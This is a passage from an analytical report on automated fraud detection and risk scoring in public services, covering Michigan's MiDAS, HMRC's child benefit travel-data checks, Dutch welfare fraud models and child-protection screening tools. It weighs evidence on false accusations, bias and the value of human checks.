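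The state's auditor general found that judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that claimants appealed, according to FOX 17. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so this doesn't give the error rate for all fraud findings.

The agency says that in most of the reversed cases, claimants had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud. MiDAS may therefore have been much better at detecting overpayments than fraud. A claimant who had been overpaid $10,000 would have to repay that amount for an honest mistake, but $50,000 after a finding of fraud. Wage records can't show whether a claimant intended fraud, and the agency had replaced the staff who might have asked.

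The error rate was about half as high in cases that involved an investigator. The investigators may not have caused this difference, because the computer referred some cases and decided others alone, and the two groups may have differed from the start. Even with an investigator involved, the agency made nearly 10,000 fraud findings that it later reversed. The investigators started from the computer's accusation, and their involvement evidently didn't guarantee a proper check.

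The review included nothing from before October 2013, so it can't show how often the agency's staff had falsely accused people. But Kohl notes that MiDAS decided more fraud cases in two years than the agency had handled in either of the previous two decades. If so, the agency averaged fewer than about 7,000 cases a year in each of those decades. MiDAS produced about 24,000 false findings a year, so the number of false accusations would have more than tripled even if every earlier accusation had been wrong.

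The agency stopped making fraud findings automatically in August 2015, and trained staff have made them since. By August 2017 it was refunding $20.8 million. In January 2024 a court approved another $20 million for about 3,000 people. Kohl writes that the agency still collects from some claimants who missed the 30-day appeal deadline, whether or not they received the notice.

Michigan still paid ineligible claims after it ended the automatic accusations. WKAR's *Final audit of unemployment agency finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (2023) reports that the agency paid more than $245 million on such claims between January 2020 and October 2022, during the pandemic, including claims in the names of prisoners. An agency needs some way to find overpayments, because missing them can be expensive.

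### Child benefit: the same match with and without a check

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Most do not have to confirm that they still qualify until the child turns 16, so a family that moves abroad without telling HMRC can keep receiving money for years. In 2024 HMRC began using Home Office records of international travel to find such families. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) compares a careful pilot with a careless rollout, so it provides the best evidence of the three cases on how much checks matter.

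In the pilot, HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants and got back a list of those who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. Airline data show who was due to travel, so a cancelled holiday can look like emigration. Someone who flew out and came home by ferry would also seem never to have returned. Experienced staff therefore checked PAYE, HMRC's payroll tax system, and dropped cases that showed signs of continuing employment. HMRC suspended payments and asked the remaining claimants for evidence only after this check.

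HMRC planned to use experienced staff for the full rollout too, but they weren't available in time. It used temporary workers instead, decided that the employment check took too much judgment for them, and moved it to the end of the process, after payments had stopped. For travel to most European countries, HMRC also gave people a 14-page form with more than 70 questions. HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun that the travel data now went back five years instead of one.

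| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Found eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Removed by the employment check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Still open in April 2026 | 0 | 628 (3%) |
| Suspended although eligible | 1,411 | 14,156 |
| Wrong suspensions per ineligible claimant found | 0.6 | 1.6 |

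The last two rows follow from the National Audit Office's counts. HMRC never contacted the 527 people in the pilot who had jobs in Britain, but in the rollout it stopped payments to all 5,327 such people before contacting them.

The missing check explains only part of the difference. Doing it first would have spared those 5,327 people, but HMRC would still have suspended about one eligible claimant for every ineligible one. The longer period covered by the travel data probably added false matches, such as parents whose child was born after the trip. HMRC's explanation for the lower share of ineligible claimants is that, after complaints, it let people confirm by telephone that they lived in Britain, so some who would have failed a stricter test may have passed. The auditors think this probably made eligibility easier to confirm. The fall from 54% to 38% therefore overstates how much worse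 the targeting became, but that doesn't excuse suspending people whose jobs were in HMRC's own records.

Marks (2026), a letter from HMRC's chief executive to a parliamentary committee, updates the count to July. About 14,400 of the claimants were eligible and 9,300, or 39%, were not. These totals supersede earlier press figures, including one that put the share wrongly targeted at 71%. Percentages taken during such an exercise can mislead, because eligible people tend to reply quickly. The share of closed cases found ineligible rose from 8% in November 2025 to 41% by February.

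Even the settled figure counts some unanswered letters as ineligible claims, because HMRC ended the benefit of people who never replied. The IRS did the same when it judged its own audits. Between March and July, the number of claimants counted as ineligible fell from 9,600 to 9,300 as people asked HMRC to reconsider and sent more evidence. Others who were eligible may have given up or never seen the letter.

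In Northern Ireland the matching hardly worked. People there often fly out of Belfast and come home through Dublin, so the records show them leaving the country but not returning. HMRC opened 826 enquiries there and found that 744 of the claimants, or 90%, were eligible.

HMRC told the auditors that it had not automated any of these decisions. Staff suspended each payment by hand. HMRC would therefore have complied with a law requiring a human to make each decision, but it still stopped payments to some 14,000 eligible families because staff had neither the experience nor the instructions to look for contrary evidence before suspending them.

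### Money was not the obstacle

HMRC had estimated that the exercise, together with some smaller ones, would save £389 million over five years at a cost of £28 million, a return of about 14 to 1. The government usually expects at least 3 to 1 from work of this kind. HMRC could have spent twice as much on checking and still expected a return of about 7 to 1. The Treasury had also given it extra money to recruit staff. But in August 2025 it did not have the experienced staff it needed, and it went ahead with the exercise anyway.

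The National Audit Office attributes this to weak oversight and doesn't accuse anyone of putting savings before accuracy. Operational staff and analysts made the change at a workshop in May 2025. Nobody assessed the risk, and no single senior official was responsible for the exercise. But the incentives described earlier still mattered, because HMRC was tracking the number of ineligible claims it found and the losses it prevented, with no targets for how it treated claimants. Its assessment had predicted only a "small additional administrational burden" for eligible families. HMRC became aware of the problem in mid-October, when calls from claimants increased, and members of parliament and journalists raised it at about the same time.

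By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, or about £63 each. It cited this as a sign that few claimants had complained. However, claimants had to show financial loss or distress to get compensation, and only about one in 280 of those wrongly suspended received any. The total is tiny next to the £60 million HMRC estimates it saved. In the inequality above, *k* was very small. HMRC did have to handle more than 22,500 telephone calls. It repaid everyone it found to be eligible, so families' main loss was going weeks without income they needed at the time.

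HMRC repaired the process faster than Australia or Michigan. Within two to four weeks of noticing the problem, it apologised and brought back a simpler employment check, and it soon stopped opening new cases. When it restarted in March 2026, at 50 cases a week, it checked employment first and gave people a month to reply before suspending payments. It also added ferry and rail records, left out people from Northern Ireland who had travelled to Ireland, and asked for two kinds of evidence instead of four. By late July it had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, finding the claimant ineligible in almost half of the closed cases. That is promising, though the share will change as slower cases close.

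Better checks also mean smaller savings than the budget assumed. Marks expects the total to fall below the £350 million forecast in 2024, and says HMRC is working with the Home Office to limit the reduction, perhaps by looking for absences over a longer period. He promises safeguards, such as excluding absences from before the family claimed the benefit. Still, HMRC is again under pressure to widen its search because of the savings forecast, months after an overly broad search flagged thousands of eligible families.

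The National Audit Office thinks the matching itself was worthwhile. In the pilot, 61% of the enquiries HMRC opened found an ineligible claimant, compared with 50% in its other child benefit checks, and its older methods had missed people who left without telling it. The auditors urge HMRC not to be deterred from trying new methods, which seems right. With the employment check in place, HMRC's payments followed the law more closely than before, and a smaller share of its enquiries involved eligible people. Without the check, HMRC still found thousands of overpayments, but in doing so it stopped payments to a larger number of people who were entitled to them.

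### Would machine learning change the outcome?

None of these systems used machine learning. Robodebt used arithmetic, MiDAS followed logic trees that programmers had written, and the child benefit exercise compared two sets of records. A model fitted to past cases might avoid their mistakes.

A risk score could avoid some of these errors because it can rank claims, so that a small team starts with the most suspicious. An averaged debt doesn't show how likely it is to be false. Suppose HMRC had enough experienced staff to check 5,000 of its 23,794 matches, and a good score had raised the share of ineligible claimants among those 5,000 to 70%. Staff would have found 3,500 ineligible claimants, and no eligible family would have lost its money without a proper check. But HMRC found about 9,300 ineligible claimants, and an agency that had already promised the larger saving would be tempted to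 suspend the other 18,794 as well, however good the score was.

A model's fraud score can also be harder to rebut than a miscalculated debt. A Robodebt claimant who found her old payslips could show exactly where the department had made its error. If a model flags someone because her claim resembles earlier frauds, she can't disprove the resemblance with a document. The agency would have to look for evidence itself, which is the work it was trying to avoid.

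Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which runs most other benefits, has committed to much larger savings than HMRC. In an October 2026 answer recorded in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), it said it had committed to saving £14.6 billion by the end of 2030–31 from its work on fraud, error and debt. It also said that it doesn't use AI or machine learning to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". The word "directly" means the statement doesn't rule out models that choose claims for staff to review. In 2024, for example, the department was using one to flag risky requests for advances of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit.

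Unlike Michigan, the department plans to add staff, up to 3,000 of them, to its counter-fraud teams. That should make it easier to check claims before acting on them. But if recruitment falls behind and the savings commitment stays the same, managers will face the choice that HMRC faced in 2025.

Unlike fixed rules, a machine learning model can also learn errors from the agency's own past decisions. The Dutch tax authority used such a model in what became the Netherlands' childcare benefits scandal. In Michigan, a developer building a model to predict fraud in 2015 would naturally have trained it on MiDAS's existing fraud findings. Of the 62,784 findings that nobody appealed, the agency later reversed 43,928. A model trained on them would have learned, among other things, to flag the kind of person who doesn't answer letters.

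## Repairing the model without changing the aim: Dutch fraud detection

The Dutch national tax authority and the cities of Rotterdam and Amsterdam have all searched for benefit fraud with models fitted to past cases. The tax authority and Rotterdam abandoned their models amid accusations of discrimination. Amsterdam tried to build a fair model and tested it against its own caseworkers, but abandoned it too.

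### The childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands pays working parents an allowance towards childcare. Over six years the tax authority, which ran the scheme, wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a reprint of a joint investigation by several newsrooms. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations pushed some families into poverty, and the government resigned over this in 2021.

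The authority picked some of these parents with a machine-learning model that gave applications a risk score. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model used nationality as an input, so a parent who wasn't Dutch could get a higher score, and ruled this discriminatory. Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* says that critics also objected to the use of income, and that it remains unclear how large a role the model played in the scandal. Staff picked other parents without any score. In one early case, they stopped the allowance of about 300 families because they suspected the childminding agency those families used.

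What happened to parents after selection depended on the law and on management. Suppose childcare cost a family €12,000 a year, the allowance covered €10,000, and the parents could prove paying only €1,800 of their €2,000 share. Reducing the allowance in proportion to the proven costs would have meant reclaiming about €167. In such cases the tax authority instead reclaimed the full allowance, and the highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019. If staff also decided that a parent had acted with intent or gross negligence, they could refuse her an ordinary repayment plan.

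Ministers had funded extra fraud checks, expecting them to pay for themselves. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote in an internal memo that the authority had acted wrongly in the childminding case and should compensate the parents, but her managers didn't follow her advice. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" and blamed ministers, lawmakers and judges as well as the tax authority. A fuller parliamentary inquiry warned in 2024 that such a scandal could happen again.

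Palmen is now the state secretary responsible for compensation. Her July 2026 letter to parliament, Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), lists five criteria for deciding whether officials treated a parent with prejudice: stopping the allowance without an individual assessment, demanding too many documents, running a "zero tolerance" investigation, failing to ask for missing information, and cutting the allowance over the slightest irregularity. All five describe what staff did, without mentioning a risk score. Removing nationality from the model would have spread this treatment more evenly between Dutch and foreign parents without making it milder.

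The state had recognised 43,753 victims by the end of 2025 and had spent about €6.9 billion on the whole compensation operation, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of government answers to the lower house. Victims received about €40,400 on average after a full assessment, and about 60% of them got the minimum of €30,000. About a third of recognised victims, 14,805 parents, had failed a quick first check and won recognition only at the full assessment. The compensation office had missed 14,083 of the 17,937 deadlines that judges had set for individual decisions.

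By June 2026 more than 20,000 parents had also claimed for further damage, such as lost income or a lost home. The government wants to settle these claims by the end of 2027, but in September the foundation that handles many of them was closing about 300 a month and needed to close at least 675 (Nieuws.nl, *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in*, 2026). In November a court in The Hague held in an interim judgment that the state had also acted unlawfully towards one victim's children (van Arendonk, *Rechter oordeelt*, 2026).

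Some of the compensation may have gone to people who were not entitled to it. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarises a report by the newspaper NRC, in which seven sources said the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. Palmen calls this account incorrect and incomplete. The dispute is partly about unanswered letters, as in Michigan and Britain. Mailing records can show that the tax authority sent a parent a standard letter before it stopped her allowance, but not whether or how she replied. Palmen says only a new assessment of every parent could settle the matter, and she has ruled that out.

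### Rotterdam's 315 inputs

Rotterdam used a machine-learning model from 2017 to 2021 to choose which of its about 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model file, and the city accidentally disclosed the training data. The model combined 500 decision trees, each of which applied up to nine tests to a person's data and was trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. It used 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills, neighbourhood and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. Each year the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring recipients, sometimes with a home visit. Developers had trained the model on past investigations labelled "yes fraud" or "no fraud", and "yes fraud" included honest mistakes.

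To isolate the effect of one trait, the journalists made two copies of the data, set everyone's gender to male in one and female in the other, changing nothing else, and compared the scores. Being a woman made a person 1.25 times as likely to be flagged. When they varied the language inputs the same way, people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as people with good Dutch. When they changed several traits at once, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as a single Dutch man.

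The results for parents show why deleting a sensitive input may achieve little. Parents were over-represented among the high scores by a factor of almost 1.7. When the journalists changed only the number of children, giving everyone one child, the factor was 1.09. Most of the gap came from other inputs correlated with having children, such as past relationships, so most of it would have remained if the city had removed parenthood from the model.

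These tests measured who got high scores, but couldn't show whether the scores were wrong more often for women or migrants, because Rotterdam withheld the outcomes of the investigations. The city's own evaluation, however, found the model only 50% better than picking people at random. Random checks found some breach of the rules in about 21% of recipients, so the model would have found breaches by roughly 32 of every 100 people investigated. Age was by far the model's most important input, yet only 52 people in its training data were under 27, or 0.4%, compared with about 7% of recipients.

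Rotterdam paused the model in 2021. According to the Pulitzer Center, outside auditors had found that people couldn't tell whether it had flagged them and that some of its data could lead to biased results. The city says it had changed the selection of inputs four times and still couldn't remove the bias. The model's code included a test for over-represented groups, but nobody had used it. In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue that the city could have foreseen the biases without a test by examining the welfare categories in the model and their history. That seems right at least for the language inputs, since an official can see without statistics that a record of who has passed a Dutch language requirement will separate migrants from other people.

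### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam had once used a cruder tool, a fraud scorecard that treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors. Dutch authorities phased out the scorecard nationally in 2020, but Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* found that several municipalities still had the same calculation in another piece of software.

The city began designing a replacement, Smart Check, in 2019 to screen new welfare applications and pick out those that deserved an investigation. Caseworkers did this by hand, and more than half of the investigations they started found nothing wrong. The city wanted fewer investigations and a higher share that found real errors. It projected that the model would keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection and save €2.4 million.

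Its developers chose a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect. They used 15 inputs, such as assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcodes. A score above 0.56 sent the application to an enforcement officer, who checked whether it needed investigating. A second officer then investigated, and a third employee made the decision, according to Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the system. The city also consulted its data protection officer, an independent privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved.

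Before putting the model into use, the city ran it on about a year of recent applications and had experts reinvestigate the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

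Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives several measures for the first version of the model.

| First version of Smart Check | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of blameless applicants flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
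| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against foreigners, and the last suggests bias against the Dutch. All four can't be equal unless the groups are alike in other ways. Let *p* be the share of a group's applications that deserve investigation, *D* the share of flags that are wrong, and *T* the share of deserving applications that the model flags. The share of blameless applicants it flags is then

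[*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [*D* / (1 − *D*)] × *T*.

If *D* and *T* are the same for two groups but *p* differs, the result must differ too. The figures in the table imply that *p* was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for the others. But *p* came from investigators' judgments, and the city admitted that their labels were open to subjective interpretation. If investigators were stricter with foreigners, part of the difference in *p* came from their bias.

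Amsterdam chose to equalise the second row, so that each group would bear the same burden of pointless investigations. It retrained the model, giving more weight to past cases in which a Western applicant deserved investigation or a non-Western applicant didn't, and less weight to the opposite cases. This almost closed the gap. In internal tests the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. However, the gap in the share of flags that were wrong widened, and so did a gap the city hadn't looked for, between full-time parents and other applicants.

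### The live pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better than they were at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had returned in the opposite direction, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than foreigners.

Accounts of the pilot differ on how well it compared the model with caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing each application at the same time as the model. Lighthouse Reports, which took part in the same investigation, writes that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' selection, so the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the model could only be compared with caseworkers' earlier results, and a change in who was applying could explain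 some of the difference.

The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory group of welfare recipients and advocates, had asked the city to stop long before. It first heard of the plan in autumn 2021, and its criticisms led the city to drop some inputs, including age. But in March 2022 it wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It called the model disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and withdrew from the discussions. On Open Research Amsterdam, the city later described the council's contribution as "valuable input".

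Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the project in November 2023 and later said he could not have justified a biased algorithm. The project had cost the city roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Staff who had wanted another year of testing pointed out that caseworkers would return to a selection process the city had found biased. By mid-2025, the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias. The city's register entry for the model, last changed in September 2025, still included the pre-pilot claims that the model treated groups more equally and judged applications better than staff did.

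### Better statistics or a different question

The staff thought the method was immature, and there is good evidence for this. More than half of the cases in the training data deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. If the true shares were 50% in the training data and 7% among real applicants, and the two groups were otherwise alike, a score of 0.56 would mean a real probability of about 9%. To flag only people with at least a 56% chance of a serious error, the city would have had to set the threshold at about 0.94. Lighthouse Reports also thinks the threshold was too low and would have been easy to raise.

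The reversed bias is harder to explain, but some of it may have been chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men (10%) and 98 women (12.2%). A gap at least this large would turn up about one time in six even if the model treated both sexes alike. A longer pilot could have settled the question for men and women, though probably not for smaller groups. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that a model could be fair to migrants in general and still unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. A pilot of this size would include too few people from such a group to measure bias against them.

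De Zwart and the Participation Council went further and argued that no correction would have been enough, because a suspicion score can't show whether the city should be searching for fraud in this way. The childcare scandal supports part of their argument: the harm from a false positive depends on what officials may do to the person flagged, and reweighting the data doesn't change that. Many benefit recipients also object to the use of AI itself. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports on a study in which even a right of appeal raised recipients' trust in AI decisions only slightly.

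Cities still have reasons to check recipients. Rotterdam's random sample found breaches in about one case in five, and a mistake that goes unnoticed for years leaves the recipient with a larger debt. Amsterdam also says that national law obliges municipalities to punish people who break the rules. A city that distrusts scores could check people at random, which spreads the burden evenly. On Rotterdam's figures, about 79 of every 100 random checks would find nothing, compared with 68 of every 100 checks selected by the model. Avoiding those 11 pointless investigations is a real benefit, but a city could also reduce the harm by making each investigation less intrusive, which would help everyone it flagged.

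Immaturity explains this pilot's failure better than the argument from principle does. Nobody tested a version with a corrected threshold, so we can't conclude from the pilot that a fair and useful model was impossible. But even a successful Smart Check would only have improved the choice of whom to investigate.

### Finding people who are owed money

De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. Rotterdam told the journalists that its checks were meant to stop people from receiving "too much or too little" for too long. Yet its model learned only from cases labelled as fraud or no fraud, so it couldn't learn who was getting too little.

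Agencies elsewhere have used similar records for that purpose. In Pennsylvania, the economists Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo worked with a non-profit that used public health-insurance records to identify about 30,000 older people who were probably eligible for food benefits but didn't receive them. They randomly assigned these people to different kinds of contact or none. Within nine months, 6% of those who heard nothing had enrolled, compared with 11% of those who got a letter and 18% of those who got a letter and an offer of help with the application. Because the assignment was random, the contact must have caused the difference. But the people who enrolled because of the contact were healthier and had higher incomes than those who enrolled unprompted.

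The American tax agency has done the same with tax returns, which it also uses to choose whom to audit. Saurabh Bhargava and Dayanand Manoli studied 35,050 people who appeared eligible for the earned income tax credit and had ignored a first reminder. About a fifth of them claimed it after a second mailing. Amsterdam has developed a way to pay some households without an application. A document from the city government, Gemeente Amsterdam, describes automatic flat-rate compensation for residents who receive supplementary welfare.

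A false positive does far less damage when an agency is looking for unclaimed benefits than when it is looking for fraud. Someone wrongly identified as eligible gets a useless letter or has an application refused, while someone wrongly suspected of fraud may have to hand over bank statements or let an investigator into her home. Under the threshold formula for false positives and false negatives, the agency can therefore act on much weaker evidence when it looks for unclaimed benefits. Bias still matters, but here it harms the groups that the model fails to identify.

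An agency spends less when it finds fraud and more when it finds eligible people who aren't enrolled. If it is judged on savings, it has little reason to build a model that finds those people, even if it already has the data. In Pennsylvania, however, enrolling more people cost the state very little because the federal government paid for the food benefits.

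## Advice to frontline staff: the evidence from child protection

Amsterdam abandoned its model after a pilot that may not have compared it properly with caseworkers. In child protection, researchers have made that comparison in randomised trials. In one trial, children had fewer hospital admissions for injury when staff could see a risk score before deciding whether to investigate. Staff made every decision and could ignore the score, so this trial is the best experimental evidence that a decision system can correct an agency's decisions.

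### From a telephone call to a score

American child-protection agencies receive about four million reports of suspected abuse or neglect a year, many from teachers, doctors and police officers, who are legally required to report. A hotline worker writes down the allegation, and screeners then have a few minutes to decide whether to "screen in" the report, which sends an investigator to the home, or screen it out, in which case the family often never learns of it. Agencies investigate about half of all reports. A needless investigation can traumatise a family, and a missed one can leave a child with someone who is hurting them. Grimon and Mills (2026) calculate in *Better Together?* that most children in California with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had already been the subject of a report that nobody investigated.

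Screeners can look up a family's history, but they rarely have time to read a long file. Rhema Vaithianathan, who leads a research centre in Auckland, has built tools with colleagues that reduce the file to a number. The best known, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, dates from 2016. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), it estimates the probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years because of serious safety problems.

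The version in the Colorado trial is a logistic regression,

ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *b*<sub>0</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + …,

where *p* is the probability of removal to foster care within two years, each *x* is a fact from the records and each *b* is its weight. Its developers fitted the weights to about 500,000 records from 2010 to 2014, using a method that sets unhelpful weights to zero. Most of the predictive power comes from the household's past dealings with child protection. The developers left out race, ethnicity and disability. The model also ignores the new allegation, because the text of incoming reports isn't on the state's servers.

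The tool converts *p* into a score from 1 to 20. A score of 1 means a probability below 0.5%, a score of 15 means 14% and a score of 20 means 48%, so the risk more than triples over the last five points. The model ranks a child whom a court later removed above one who stayed at home 76% of the time.

### The Colorado trial

The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 in one of Colorado's largest counties, where teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to screen reports. After someone read out the allegation, a team member looked up the score. The software showed the score for randomly chosen families and withheld it for the rest. Each family stayed in the same group if it was reported again. The sample contained 4,681 children. Consulting the score was voluntary, but staff wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it. They investigated about 30%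 of reports, and having the score didn't change that rate.

Grimon and Mills then linked the children to statewide hospital records. The *p*-value in the table is the chance of a difference at least this large if the score had no effect.

| Hospital visits or admissions | Average per child without the score | Change with the score | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
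| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Substance use or exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Diagnosed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |

Injury admissions fell by 21% in the full sample, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%. An earlier draft, with tables covering only the 3,431 children reported in the trial's first year, put the fall at 29%. No single row of the table is convincing on its own, but all six estimates are in the same direction. An index that weights them equally fell by 0.05 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had listed their outcomes in advance in the AEA RCT Registry, but had not said how they would combine them. Other ways of combining them gave similar results, the weakest with a *p*-value of 0.100. The share of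 children in the worst 1% of the index fell by 60%, which is a much clearer result, but they hadn't planned to test it. The score probably protected some children, but the trial was too small to establish how many.

The evidence on racial gaps is thinner. Without the score, staff were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-median scores than other children with similar scores. This gap disappeared when staff had the score, but the sample included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23. Differences in later harm between ethnic groups, between girls and boys, and between richer and poorer children also roughly halved, but these changes could be due to chance. An earlier draft called them highly significant because of a software error, which Grimon and Mills have since corrected.

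Their study is part of a research programme led by Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, who build these tools, but the hospital data came from outside both the programme and the agency.

### What staff did with the score

The chance of an investigation was nearly the same at every score, with or without the tool, though one would expect it to be higher for the children with the highest scores. Many high-scoring families already had an open case or a recent investigation, so another visit might have added little.

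Staff instead seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores. Suppose a team can investigate 300 of 1,000 children, and 100 are in danger. If it chose at random, it would reach 30 of those 100 on average. If the score helps it reach 45, the team visits 15 more children in danger without investigating more families.

To look for such an improvement, Grimon and Mills examined the children whom staff had chosen not to investigate. Random assignment meant that the groups with and without scores should have faced the same danger at the start. If the uninvestigated children came to less harm in the group with scores, staff must have been better at recognising who was safe. These children's harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower in that group, a borderline result. Investigators, who didn't see the score, also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited in the group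 with scores, compared with 6% in the other.

The teams' notes suggest how this happened. When staff could see the score, they more often mentioned siblings and custody and used words such as "new" and "prior". Grimon and Mills think the score spared staff the work of piecing together a family's history, so that they could ask what had changed since. The benefits were concentrated in difficult cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. This account is plausible, but the changes in wording were small, and the trial can't rule out that any number on the screen would have drawn attention to the family's past.

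### Could the score have decided alone?

The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided whether to investigate. State law requires investigating some allegations regardless of the family's history, and forbids investigating allegations that don't amount to abuse or neglect. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated what would have happened if the algorithm had selected the 30% of children with the highest scores for investigation. An earlier draft describes the method.

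Where staff and the algorithm would have agreed, they used the child's actual outcome. Where staff had investigated a child whom the algorithm would have left alone, they assumed in the algorithm's favour that leaving the child alone would have done no harm. Where the algorithm would have investigated a child whom staff had left alone, they replaced the child's harm *y* with

max(*y* − *R*, *H*),

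where *R* is the assumed benefit of an investigation and *H* is the lowest possible value of the index. They tried a range of values for *R*.

If *R* was below one standard deviation, staff with the score did better than the algorithm alone, but the difference was within the margin of error. A larger *R* is hard to believe, since even the children courts removed during the trial had an index only 0.46 standard deviations above the others. The trial is therefore good evidence that the score helped staff, but only weak evidence that they would outperform the algorithm alone.

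We need far fewer assumptions to work out whom the algorithm would have investigated. It would have chosen significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than unaided staff did. The algorithm also had no access to the new allegation. One that could read the caller's account, such as a language model, might do better.

### Allegheny County adds a default

In Allegheny County, high scores from the tool come with a recommendation. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compares reports from before and after the tool was introduced. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan disclose that the county hired them to build the tool and that both were still working with the county on other projects in 2024.

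According to the 2024 working version by Rittenhouse and colleagues, the screener sees the words "High Risk Protocol" instead of a number if the score is above 17 and a child in the report is 16 or younger. The software then recommends an investigation by default, and staff need a supervisor's approval to decide against one. The tool affects only reports that the county may legally dismiss, most of which allege neglect.

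Before the tool, screeners investigated reports about Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than reports about White children. The gap then narrowed by 3.3 points. Among similar reports with the same score, the gap started at 6.4 points and narrowed by 3.1. Screeners also became more alike, and fewer showed very large racial gaps. The overall gap widened again in later years, but the improvement among high-scoring reports lasted.

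The racial gap in removals within three months of a report narrowed by 1.7 percentage points, or about half. Rittenhouse and colleagues used a comparison group of allegations that the county must always investigate. The tool couldn't affect those decisions, so a general change in how courts or caseworkers treated Black families should have appeared there too. The estimate is imprecise, significant only at the 10% level, but a simpler before-and-after comparison gave a similar figure.

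The gap narrowed most at the highest scores, where the default usually applied and where investigations became more common. NCCPR (2019), an advocacy group, had already objected to counting it as success when an agency achieves equality by "ensnaring more white children in the system instead of fewer children of color". That seems to describe much of what happened at the highest scores. Investigating those White children may still have been right if they were in danger. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that false positives and false negatives fell for both Black and White children, but they identified mistakes by whether a court later removed the child, which is the same proxy the tool uses.

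### Other counties, other responses

Maria Fitzpatrick and others ran a separate trial in Douglas County, Colorado. According to Grimon and Mills, it found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates, but the pandemic disrupted it and it was too small to detect effects on children. It also randomised meetings instead of families, so staff might see a family's score after one report but not after the next.

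*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) draws on transcripts of 41 of those meetings, which covered 207 reports, some with a score and some without. None of the researchers had helped develop the tool. Staff welcomed scores that confirmed their view, and one called mid-range scores "useless". When a score contradicted them, they usually explained it away. In one neglect case, a caseworker dismissed a score of 19 as inflated because the child still had food and soap and had eventually made it home from school. Only two decisions changed because of a high score.

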